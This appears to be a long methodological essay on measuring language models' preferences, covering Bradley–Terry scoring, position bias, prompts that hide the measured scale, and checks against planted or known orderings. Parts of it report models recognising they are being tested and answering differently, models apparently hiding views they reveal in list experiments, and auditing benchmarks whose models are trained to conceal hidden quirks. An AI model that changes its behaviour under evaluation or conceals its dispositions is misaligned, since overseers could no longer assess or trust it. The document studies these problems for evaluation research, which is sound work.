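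The accuracy of these predictions is easy to misread. If a model picks one problem over another 79 percent of the time, even perfect scores can predict only 79 percent of its individual choices between them. A model that always picks the option listed first is completely predictable but has shown no preference between problems. Researchers should check how much the scores improve on predictions made from the position term alone. They should also compare predicted percentages with observed ones, because accuracy treats a 55 percent prediction the same as a 95 percent prediction for the same option.

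Another check is to look for circular triples, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three choices can turn out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so if a model chooses at random, 25 percent of triples will be circular on average.

A model with a stable ranking will also produce some circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because its choices vary between runs. If A leads B by 226 points and B leads C by another 226, about 9 percent of single runs through the three pairs will be circular. This share rises as the tasks become closer in attractiveness. Researchers should therefore compare the observed share with the share the fitted scores predict, as well as with the 25 percent expected from random choices.

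Finally, the researcher can repeat the whole test in new conversations and correlate the two sets of scores. If they correlate at only 0.8, chance accounts for some of the differences between options, and the scores are unlikely to correlate with anything else much above 0.9. Wang and colleagues warn that new runs of their experiments may also give different results because companies can change the models they offer online. Agreement between runs shows only that the result is repeatable, and an uncorrected position bias would be repeatable too.

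### Circular choices in stronger and weaker models

Wang and colleagues found fewer circular triples in more capable models, and the result held when they replaced their capability index with other measures. For choices between questions, the correlation between capability and circular triples was −0.67 with the original index and ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 with six alternatives, including scores on a science exam and the models' release dates.

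Position bias explains some of this trend. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair and counted circular triples from the raw choices, without correcting for position. Under that procedure, a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing between the questions at random, so about 25 percent of its triples will be circular.

The models excluded for this check had a position effect of at least 200 points, enough to turn an even choice into a 76 percent chance of choosing one position. Excluding them weakened the trend for questions and left no clear trend for occupational tasks.

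None of the six models excluded from the question analysis reasoned before answering. They weren't all weak, since they included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. But the six least capable models in the study also answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore be an effect of reasoning, which gives a model time to compare both options. Running the same models with reasoning switched on and off would help separate the two effects.

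Wang and colleagues also measured preference strength as the average distance between the fitted choice probabilities and 50 percent. Strength correlated with capability at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for occupational tasks. They calculated strength after removing the position effect, so it seems to be better evidence than the circular triples.

Position bias can still indirectly make a model's preferences seem weaker than they are. If position decides most of a model's choices, those choices contain little information about the tasks. The fitting method includes a small penalty that pulls scores toward zero, which keeps them from becoming infinite when an option wins every time. The less information there is about a task, the closer the penalty pulls its score to zero.

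### What a score of zero means

Bradley–Terry scores are relative and can't show that a model likes any of the options. Adding 500 points to every score would change none of the predicted choices, so researchers have to choose where to put zero, usually at the average of the options they tested. The negative scores that Wang and colleagues report for ethical judgments mean that models chose them less often than the average question in the set. Adding a batch of obscene questions to the set would have raised those scores without any change in the models.

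Two scores are comparable only if a chain of choices connects the options. Wang and colleagues split their questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question of each type in each group, and never compared questions from different groups. The penalty centres each group's scores on zero. This does little harm to comparisons between types, because every group contains every type. But if a question scores 200 in one group and another scores 100 in a different group, the scores don't show which one a model would choose.

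Letting the model opt out can give preference scores a more meaningful zero, much like the baseline in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4. *Social Priors* included opting out as an option and fixed its score at zero, so a positive score means the model would choose that task over opting out more than half the time. The study used 2,272 comparisons per model and calculated a score for each kind of beneficiary, with separate terms for position and tedium.

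None of the 20 triples the researchers checked was circular. This makes random choice unlikely, but such a small sample could miss occasional circular triples. If 10 percent of all triples were circular, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 12 percent of the time.

To test whether reading about AI users changes a model's preferences, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents. These described most users in one of four ways: as helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just getting a task done. The table compares the original model with the copy that read about exploitative users. It shows how much higher tasks that help the user score than otherwise similar tasks, in unconverted Bradley–Terry scores, with the chance of choosing to help the user in brackets.

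| Alternative to helping the user | Original model | Copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a third party | 1.57 (83%) | 0.15 (54%) |
| Benefiting the model itself | 2.82 (94%) | 0.90 (71%) |
| Benefiting no one | 2.94 (95%) | 1.40 (80%) |

These leads don't depend on where the researchers put zero. But the researchers also found that all four copies gave every kind of task a lower score than the original model did, which they could see only because of the opt-out. Centring the scores on the average task would have hidden a drop that affected all tasks equally.

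Training could have caused the drop without making the copies more inclined to avoid work. If it made them less decisive in general, all their scores would have moved closer to zero. That can't fully explain the results for the copy trained on exploitative users, because its three leads shrank by different proportions, from about 50 to about 90 percent. The researchers also trained copies of a second model, OLMo, whose task preferences showed less clear patterns.

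Even with the opt-out set at zero, a positive score doesn't show that a model likes a task, because a model trained to be useful may choose almost any task over doing nothing. The zero also depends on how the opt-out is worded. If a model is less inclined to choose "End the conversation" than "Take a break", replacing the second with the first will raise all the task scores together. Testing several wordings would show how much the scores shift.

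### When one ranking isn't enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single ranking lies behind all of a model's choices and treats inconsistencies as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and sampled each version repeatedly.

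They used a stricter test than counting circular triples. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, a single ranking implies that it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that picks A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent and A over C 60 percent breaks this rule, even though A still comes first and C last. The researchers simulated choices from a single ranking with random noise to see how large the violations would be if noise were the only cause. In nearly every case, the real violations were significantly larger. This was still true when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so changes to those parts of the prompt can't fully explain the violations.

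Some of the choices were circular. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it assumes that the language model first picks one of the rankings, with a fixed probability for each. It then either chooses at random or follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that ranking:

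P(A over B) = Σ w_k · [r_k / 2 + (1 − r_k) · P_k(A over B)]

Here w_k is the probability of using ranking k, r_k is the chance of a random choice under that ranking, and P_k is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores. The symbol Σ means adding the results for all the rankings.

To compare using several rankings with using one, the researchers divided the pairs into five parts and predicted the choices in each part from the other four. Several rankings predicted the choices as well as one ranking or better in most cases. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one ranking for jokes and cities, but their estimates put five of the seven models well above one ranking for jokes, and four for cities. Extra rankings that don't improve predictions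 may be a product of the fitting method.

The exact number of rankings is also uncertain. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway car was 4.89, close to the method's maximum of five. In tests on artificial data, the method became less reliable at five rankings. Four of the 28 fits to the language models' choices also had technical problems. The finding that one ranking often isn't enough is better supported than any particular count.

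A model whose choices fit several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values, since several rankings also appeared on questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices between cities fit three main rankings. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41 percent, put Denver third, and the other put it 41st. The model seems to have been consistently confused about Denver.

A model could also produce circular choices without switching between rankings. For instance, it might compare the athlete and the executive by occupation, but the executive and the old woman by age. Chawla and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but don't test it against theirs. They claim only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

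These results don't contradict the low rate of circular triples that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models. Choices can break the stricter rule without being circular, and the two studies used different models and options. Mazeika and colleagues also used a formula that allows more noise for some options than others, which can account for some violations of the stricter rule but not for a model that usually makes circular choices.

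If a model does switch between rankings, describing it as having a single preference can be misleading. Suppose a model strongly prefers hard problems in 60 percent of its answers and easy ones in the other 40 percent. Overall, hard problems would score 70 points higher than easy ones, as they would for a model with a single weak preference. The scores would correctly predict how often the model picks hard problems, but each answer would come from a strong preference.

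Repeating one pair can't distinguish between these cases, because both models would pick the hard problem 60 percent of the time. The researcher could instead ask for two choices in the same reply, one between a hard and an easy algebra problem and one between a hard and an easy geometry problem. If the model switches between strong preferences and keeps to one within a reply, it will usually choose two hard problems or two easy ones. If it has a single weak preference and makes each choice independently, it will choose one hard problem and one easy one in about 48 percent of replies.

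## Keeping the measured scale out of the prompt

A gap between the scores of hard and easy problems is evidence of a preference about difficulty only if the model was choosing between the problems themselves. If the prompt mentions difficulty, the model may answer a different question, such as how an assistant should feel about hard work. Keeping any mention of difficulty out of the prompt reduces this risk.

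### How a name can change the answer

Developers train models to stay neutral on many subjects. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, note that models trained this way tend to hedge when openly asked for a value judgment. A model might therefore deny having any preference about difficulty and still choose the harder problem most of the time.

Models also tend to give answers that sound good. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personas with known personality profiles and had them fill in personality questionnaires. On ordinary rating scales, the answers leaned consistently toward socially desirable traits. They leaned much less when the models had to choose between statements that were about equally desirable, and they still largely matched the profiles. A taste for challenges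 also sounds better than a taste for easy work, so naming difficulty as the measured scale would draw the model's attention to the more flattering answer.

Running the same choices with and without a name is the most direct way to find out whether the name matters. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, did this with DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has two possible actions, listed with the values that support them. In one, Emma has to decide whether to make her health status public. Honesty and courage favour telling people, while privacy and independence favour keeping quiet. The original prompt gave only the dilemma and told the model to answer "Action 1" or "Action 2". A second version added the values behind each action, and Nair and Wang counted how often the decision stayed the same.

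Decisions were generally more stable after models had been further trained as assistants, except in Llama 3 8B. They were also generally more stable in larger Llama 3 and Qwen2 models than in smaller ones. A decision can be stable because naming the values made no difference, or because the model had already worked them out from the dilemma and the names added no information. The second explanation would make the result of assistant training less surprising, since that training teaches a model which answers people approve of and might be expected to make it more responsive to named values. Larger models are probably better at working out the values for themselves.

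Some of the changed decisions may also have been noise, since a model that answers erratically will decide some dilemmas differently even when given the same prompt twice. Running the original prompt twice would show how many changes to expect by chance. The second version named values on both sides, so it gave little hint about which action was better. Naming a single scale with one flattering end could have a larger effect.

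### Recognising a test

Even if the prompt never mentions difficulty, a model may detect that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

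Those models were told what to look for, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. Models can also represent the difference internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that the models use it.

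The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed how models behaved on safety-related tasks.

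Such tasks usually have an obviously good answer, but most preference tests don't. This is one reason Wang and colleagues think test awareness matters less in their experiments. The reason is weaker when the test measures a preference for difficulty, because a model that suspects a test of its ability might choose the hard problem to show what it can do, or the easy one to avoid a mistake.

### A procedure, worked through for difficulty

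Some steps for hiding a scale are common in published preference studies. Others come from survey design, especially the factorial survey, in which respondents judge fictional people or situations whose details vary at random. Researchers then estimate how much each detail affected the judgments. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models.

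| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Fix the scale and have the items rated on it | Published studies. Jee and Shaw sorted films into groups before asking about them |
| Balance the items on topic, length and wording | Published studies. Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks at equal output length |
| Let the items vary on other properties too | Factorial surveys |
| Use a new conversation for each choice | Published studies |
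| Score the choices afterwards | Published studies |
| Ask a separate instance what the test measures | Psychology, where experimenters often ask participants what they thought a study was about |

Suppose the researcher wants to measure a preference about difficulty with three prompts. She first has people grade a pool of items from 1 to 5, leaves out items on which they disagree widely, and makes 40 pairs for each prompt. Each pair contains a hard and an easy item of similar length and style:

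- **Task:** "Pick one of these problems and solve it." Option A is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. How long is the journey?" Option B is "A gardener has 20 metres of fence. What is the largest rectangle she can enclose?"
- **Topic:** "Write 200 words for a maths newsletter on one of these subjects." The options are how to find the area of a triangle and how to find the area under a parabola.
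- **Recommendation:** "I have a free hour on Saturday. Which of these should I try?" The options are a quick crossword about food and a cryptic crossword about films.

None of the prompts contains words such as "hard", "simple" or "challenging". The researcher also removes indirect clues, such as school years, time limits and the names of competitions.

A drawback of balancing two options in everything but difficulty is that their difference in difficulty stands out more. The triangle and the parabola are well matched, so a reader can easily notice the difference. The crosswords also differ in theme, which gives the model another possible reason for its choice. Across the 40 pairs, the cryptic crossword is about films as often as it is about food, so a preference for films can't be mistaken for a preference for difficulty.

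The other differences have to be inside each pair, because the model sees only one pair per conversation. Survey designers can hide a question among unrelated ones, but here the model would never see the others. The researcher still needs a new conversation each time, because a series of choices gives the model more chances to spot the pattern. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more desirable answers once they had seen enough questions to infer that someone was assessing them.

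She runs every pair in both orders, five times each, which gives 400 choices per prompt. After collecting all the choices, she matches them to the difficulty grades and calculates scores separately for each prompt. She should expect the recommendation prompt to hide the scale least well, because anyone advising a stranger about puzzles will think about how hard they are, even if the stranger doesn't mention it.

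Next she tests whether the prompts hide the scale. She shows each prompt to a separate instance of the model, which hasn't made a choice, and asks what someone might learn by sending it to many models. She does the same with pairs of equally difficult items. If 30 of 50 instances mention difficulty for the real pairs and 5 of 50 mention it for the equal pairs, the model can often work out the scale, at least when it is asked to look for one.

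The comparison with equal pairs is necessary because, as Li and colleagues warn, the question itself can suggest to the model that it is looking at a test. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Their transcripts included GDPval, the collection of work tasks that Wang and colleagues also used. GPT-5.4 classed these transcripts as tests more than 89 percent of the time when asked where they came from, but at most 5 percent of the time when asked about the motive behind them. The researcher should therefore ask in several ways.

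A result can still be valid if the model can guess the scale being measured. To check, a researcher can compare the pairs whose purpose separate instances of the model guessed with the pairs whose purpose they missed, as long as the gaps in difficulty are similar. If the model takes the harder item 70 percent of the time in both groups, guessing the scale probably didn't produce the preference. If it does so 80 percent of the time in the guessed pairs and 52 percent in the others, guessing may well have produced it.

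She can also add the sentence "These problems differ in difficulty" and see how many choices change. Two runs of the original prompt measure the noise. If those runs differ on 12 percent of pairs and naming the scale changes 35 percent, naming it affects the choices. If naming it changes only 13 percent, the result is ambiguous, as in the DailyDilemmas test. The scale may not affect the model's choices, or the model may have recognized it without being told. The separate instances' guesses help to decide between these explanations.

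Finally, she can search the model's replies and any visible reasoning for signs of suspicion. *Value Leakage* includes a scoring guide for this, which counts even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite a result that models without a reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of it.

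### Films and critical acclaim

Jee and Shaw asked eight models, "Which of these two films do you prefer?" and showed them only the films' titles and release years. The prompt didn't mention critical acclaim, the scale they were measuring.

The researchers had sorted 200 films beforehand using a critics' list of the 1,000 greatest films and a ranking of films by worldwide box office. Eighty films appeared only on the critics' list, 80 only on the box-office ranking and 40 on both. Each model made 20,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the models chose a film that was only on the critics' list over one that was only on the box-office ranking.

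| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70.3% | 87.8% |
| Mistral | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| Alibaba | 66.3% | 79.7% |
| Anthropic | 65.6% | 77.7% |

Fame can't explain this preference for acclaimed films, because the typical box-office hit had about 12 times as many user votes on IMDb as the typical critics' favourite. Quality as judged by ordinary viewers explains some of it, since the critics' favourites also had higher user ratings, which were the strongest single predictor of a film's score. The two groups' average scores were 0.97 standard deviations apart before any adjustment and 0.70 apart after adjustment for the films' age, number of votes and user ratings, so most of the preference remained.

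Rewording the question to ask which film the model liked more, or which was closer to its taste, changed the rankings only modestly, with correlations averaging between 0.84 and 0.88 in the four models tested. But asking which film the model would recommend to a general audience produced rankings that correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. A researcher who used only the recommendation prompt could have reached a different conclusion about the models' preferences.

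The prompt didn't disclose the scale, but a model familiar with the films could infer it from their titles. *Pather Panchali*, an Indian art-house classic from 1955, was among the models' favourites, and *The Angry Birds Movie*, a commercial product, was near the bottom. A model that recognises this difference may treat a question about preference as a test of good taste. Larger models chose acclaimed films more often, which could mean that they have a stronger preference or that they are better at guessing which answer would seem cultured. Jee and Shaw suggest repeating the test with plot summaries instead of titles, which would remove the influence of the films' reputations as long as the model couldn't recognise the films from their plots.

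### Hiding the answer instead of the scale

A list experiment openly includes the sensitive statement in the prompt but hides the model's answer to it. One group of respondents sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the extra statement doesn't affect the answers to the others, the difference between the average counts is the share who endorse it:

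Share endorsing = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

Suppose a researcher gives a model four harmless statements in 100 separate conversations. In another 100, she adds "Hard problems are more rewarding than easy ones". The invented results are:

| Number of statements endorsed | Four statements | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 conversations | 55 conversations |
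| 3 | 10 conversations | 40 conversations |
| 4 | 0 conversations | 5 conversations |
| Average | 2.10 | 2.50 |

The difference is 0.40, so she estimates that the model endorses the extra statement 40 percent of the time. With 100 conversations in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 53 percent.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, used this method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The four extra statements said that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Adding the surveillance statement raised the count in all three models. The other three statements raised it in Claude and Gemini but had almost no effect in GPT-5. When asked directly, yes or no, Claude endorsed none of the four statements, while Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only the one about surveillance. Chupilkin concludes that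 the lists revealed approval that Claude and Gemini hide when asked directly.

To check whether the models were simply reporting higher numbers for longer lists, he added the false statement that the Sun rises in the west. The counts didn't rise, so the models weren't doing this. Adding a true statement would have been a useful second check, because it should raise the average by exactly 1 if the models count accurately.

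The lists also hid the answers less well than a good survey of people would. Two of the four harmless statements were plainly true and two plainly false, so a model that judges them correctly reports 2, and a count of 3 reveals that it endorsed the extra statement. Survey designers avoid this by choosing harmless statements on which people differ. If Claude was deliberately hiding its views, it had nearly as much reason to hide them here as when asked directly. A simpler explanation is that training has taught it to avoid saying "yes" to torture but hasn't affected how it counts. Agreeing that something can *sometimes* be justified is also a much weaker position than favouring it.

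List experiments measure what a model says it agrees with, so they can check a stated preference but can't replace choices between tasks.

### When the model can work out the scale

A model can infer the measured scale from the contrast between the options, even if the prompt doesn't name it. Factorial surveys are supposed to make that harder by changing many details at once. People tend to answer more frankly when they judge a whole description than when they are asked directly about a social group. Weeber and colleagues tested whether this also works for language models, using four such surveys with eleven models and roughly 500 people per survey.

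In one survey, respondents acted as landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. The descriptions varied in gender identity, occupation, hobby and several other details. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men who were not trans. The six instruction-trained models rated trans women between 0 and 0.15 points higher. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the approving response that models learned in training, no matter how many other details the description includes.

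To support this explanation, they gave the models two other bias tests and found stereotypes against many of the same groups. That evidence is limited, since a model could favour a trans applicant for a flat and still produce stereotypes in other kinds of text. One version of Mistral 7B without instruction training also rated trans women 0.17 points higher. Later training can't explain that result, although versions without instruction training often gave unusable answers.

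A preference may still appear when the scale is visible to the model, provided the model hasn't been trained to give a particular answer. In the same survey, people rated waiters 0.27 points lower than engineers, and five of the six instruction-trained models also rated them lower, by 0.05 to 0.16 points. The applicant's occupation and gender identity were equally visible to the models, but they showed the human bias only for occupation. Difficulty is probably closer to occupation than to gender identity. Leaving out the scale's name is unlikely to make much difference for scales such as harm or honesty, on which developers train models heavily.

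## Testing the method on orderings known in advance

A prompt that hides difficulty from a model can still fail to measure the model's preference about difficulty. The researcher therefore first tests the whole procedure on an ordering she already knows. If the procedure fails that test, she has little reason to trust a result that ranks hard problems above easy ones.

A researcher learns less when the method recovers a known ordering than when it fails to. The known ordering may be easier to detect than the unknown one, or it may affect the model's choices differently. The value of a success therefore depends on where the known ordering came from.

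### Sources of a known ordering

| Source | Example | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Which of two names comes first in the alphabet | The model answers consistently and the scoring works | Whether the method can find a preference |
| Instruction | "You like geometry best, then algebra" | A preference in the prompt affects the choices | Whether the method can find one that isn't in the prompt |
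| Persona | A mathematician who dislikes writing prose | A preference implied by a character affects the choices | The exact order, which a persona seldom settles |
| Training | A copy of the model trained to favour geometry | The method finds a preference that the prompt doesn't contain | Whether it would find a weaker one |
| Ladder | Seven versions of one outcome, from worst to best | Choices follow an order that nearly everyone accepts | What happens when people disagree about the order |

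To check the rankings in their study of donation advice, Slama and colleagues repeated the pairwise comparisons and the direct ranking of 36 recipients, but asked for alphabetical order instead of preferences. The alphabetical rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.999 or higher in every model.

The models could evidently answer thousands of separate questions consistently, and the scoring could turn their answers into a sensible ranking. In the preference results, the two rankings agreed at only 0.91 to 0.92. Since the same formats produced almost perfect agreement on the alphabet, the disagreement about preferences probably came from less stable judgments about the recipients.

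But the prompt named the alphabet as the criterion, so the control tested whether models could rank on request, not whether the method could recover an undisclosed scale. It also compared the models' answers with each other instead of with the alphabet. A model that sorted every name by its last letter would have passed. That mistake is unlikely with the alphabet, but a researcher who knows the correct order should compare her scores with it directly.

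Slama and colleagues ruled out alphabetical order as an explanation for the preference rankings because those rankings had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.09 with the alphabetical ones. With only 36 recipients, this check could have missed a weak alphabetical tendency, since even a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with the results.

A factual order is also hard to test with a hidden scale, because the prompt usually has to ask for that order. When Chawla and colleagues had models compare cities by population, they asked which city was larger. If they had asked which city the model would rather write about, they would have had no reason to expect a ranking by size.

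### Planting an order and recovering it

To test the method with a hidden scale, the researcher asks a colleague to put six branches of mathematics in a random order and to give a model matching preferences, by instruction or by training. The colleague keeps the order secret until the researcher has finished scoring, so she can't adjust her analysis to fit it.

Her prompts don't mention preferences or branches of mathematics. One says, "Pick one of these problems and solve it." Six branches make 15 pairs, and with ten pairs of problems for each, shown in both orders, she collects 300 choices. She collects another 300 with a recommendation prompt. She then calculates Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt, ranks the branches and opens her colleague's list. Suppose the task prompt gives these results:

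| Branch | Planted rank | Recovered rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Algebra | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Number theory | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Logic | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Combinatorics | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The rank correlation, also called Spearman's ρ, measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a branch's two ranks and n is the number of branches. ρ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed orders. The squared differences in the table add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

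A high correlation could also arise by chance, so she calculates how often it would. Six branches can be ordered in 720 ways. One of these matches the planted order exactly, five differ by a single swap of neighbours, and six differ by two separate swaps of neighbours. A random ranking would therefore agree at least this well 12 times in 720, or 1.7 percent of the time. With only four branches, even a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 24, or 4.2 percent of the time.

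The rank correlation ignores the distances between scores. In the example, probability and algebra changed places, which matters little if their scores were 10 Elo points apart but is a more serious error if the method put algebra 200 points ahead. The researcher should look at the scores as well as the ranks.

She also repeats the test on the original model, without the planted preference. If the original already ranks the branches in nearly the same order, the method may have found preferences the model had before the colleague planted any. In that case, the change in each branch's score is more informative than its final rank.

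The researcher can also use the original model to estimate the false-alarm rate, which is how often the procedure reports a preference that doesn't exist. The colleague randomly divides a large set of geometry problems into six groups, and the researcher tests whether the model prefers any group. She uses random groups instead of the six branches because the model may have real preferences among the branches. She repeats the test with 20 different random divisions. At a 5 percent threshold, she should get about one false alarm. If she gets six, the procedure reports preferences too easily, perhaps because it counts repeated answers to the same pair as independent evidence.

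### Preferences supplied by an instruction

The easiest way to give a model a known preference is to state it in the prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the tasks shown to Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models' choices of tasks about the named subject shifted in the expected direction.

For these tasks, the study reports a correlation of about 0.95 between the changes an instruction caused in the models' choices and the changes it caused in the output of a probe, a formula that estimates preferences from a model's internal activity. The researchers were testing the probe and used the choices as the standard. The correlation doesn't show how accurately a set of choices would recover a planted ranking of six preferences, because each instruction planted only a like or a dislike.

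The researchers also tried less obvious cases, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. With instructions about one subject at a time, the correlation between the probe and the choices was 0.86 across eight subjects. It was 0.88 when the instructions set two preferences against each other, as in "You love cheese; you find math tedious." These conflicts are useful for testing the probe but less useful as known orderings, because nobody can say beforehand how much a model that loves cheese and dislikes mathematics should want to solve a mathematics problem about cheese.

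In another test, the instruction was one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. One version of the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI, the other found them painfully dull, and the other nine sentences stayed the same. Comparing the probe's results for the two versions identified the matching task among 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen, while guessing would have been right about once in 50 cases. A single detail can therefore have a specific effect on how a model represents its options, even when most of the description is about something else.

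The weakness of all these tests is that the model can read its preference in the prompt. Even if the researcher asks it to "pick one of these problems" without mentioning geometry, a preceding sentence saying that it loves geometry reveals what she is measuring. The model can then choose the geometry problem just by playing the role it was given. A separate instance of the model, shown the whole prompt and asked what the test measures, would probably name geometry at once.

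An instructed preference is still a useful first test. If the method can't recover one, there may be a fault in the choice of items, the scoring or the program that reads the answers, and the researcher can fix it before paying for training. Success shows that those parts work, but not that the method can find a preference that isn't stated in the prompt.

### Preferences planted by training

Training can give a model a preference that doesn't appear in the prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to adopt 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and mathematical ones and one that hides malice in helpful advice. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained the small models to favour those answers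 over their own. They then trained each small model on 12,000 texts in which it reflected on its new character or talked to itself.

To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had chosen. They then sent it an ordinary user message. GLM 4.5 Air read the reply and judged which trait the model had adopted. The researchers drew the traits from a list of about 150 and used 25,000 judgments to calculate Elo scores.

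The scores changed in ways that fit the characters. The loving character avoided traits such as arrogance, while the malicious one became more argumentative and less remorseful. The three models' rankings also became more alike, with their average rank correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. This suggests that the test detected something all three had learned from the same training.

It is less clear that the models were *choosing* a trait. A model trained to be sarcastic may sound sarcastic whatever trait it picks, and the judge would then conclude that it chose sarcasm. The researchers could test for this by having the model name its choice before replying and checking whether the reply matches. The judge had also written the answers used to train the characters, so it may have been unusually good at recognising the kind of sarcasm it had written. Using a different judge would help with this.

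The method also showed the model the names of the traits, so the scale wasn't hidden. Choices between tasks would better test whether a hidden scale can be recovered. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* measured the task choices of the Llama 3.1 8B versions that Maiya and colleagues had trained. The malicious version's scores had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, so training a character can greatly change which tasks a model picks. But the training statements describe how a character speaks more than which tasks it prefers, so there is no planted ranking to compare with the results. The mathematical character would be a good place to start, since it should choose mathematics problems more often than the original model does.

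In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned an open model to have particular numerical levels of risk aversion. The model then chose between investments described by their expected return and the spread of possible returns, and its choices matched the targets with high precision. This comes closer to a full test than using a character does, because the researchers knew how strong each preference should be as well as its direction.

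Even so, the test favoured the method. The researchers trained the model to weigh risk and return according to a particular formula, then used the same formula to estimate its preferences from its choices. Preferences that they didn't train into the model may not follow that formula. For example, a model might accept any risk below a certain level and refuse anything above it, in which case a single measure of risk aversion would describe it poorly.

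It would be harder still to detect a preference in a model trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, which it calls quirks. One of its prompts has a model rewrite answers to remove any hint of the quirk, even if this makes them slightly off-topic. A model trained on such answers would probably deny its quirk when asked directly, so it would be a good test of a method that doesn't rely on direct questions.

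But concealment could affect the choices as well. A model that secretly favours geometry and has learned to hide this might avoid geometry problems, and a researcher would then recover the reverse of the planted order. To distinguish this from a general failure of the method, she can train two copies of the model to have the same preference and teach only one to hide it.

### Ladders from worse to better

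A ladder, which is a set of versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best, gives a researcher a known ordering that she doesn't have to plant. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, meant to differ in only one property. For instance, the versions of an outcome about receiving a generator could range from a poor generator to an excellent one.

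People then reviewed the ladders and flagged 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 audited 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100. For a ladder to be kept, GPT-5.5 had to prefer the better version in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons, put all seven versions in the intended order, and not find serious faults in most of the steps.

In the main experiment, the models chose between one step of a ladder and an unrelated statement. They didn't see two steps together, so the prompt gave no sign of the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 such statements, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the two options in half the trials. For each ladder and statement, they got seven win rates, one per step. A model had kept the ladder's order if a better step never won less often than a worse one. For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent keep the order, but changing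 the 65 to 48 would break it.

Sixteen model configurations kept the order in an average of 59.5 percent of cases. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. The table shows five of the configurations. Its last column gives the share of cases with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

| Model | Better step chosen directly | Order kept | Significant trend |
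|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
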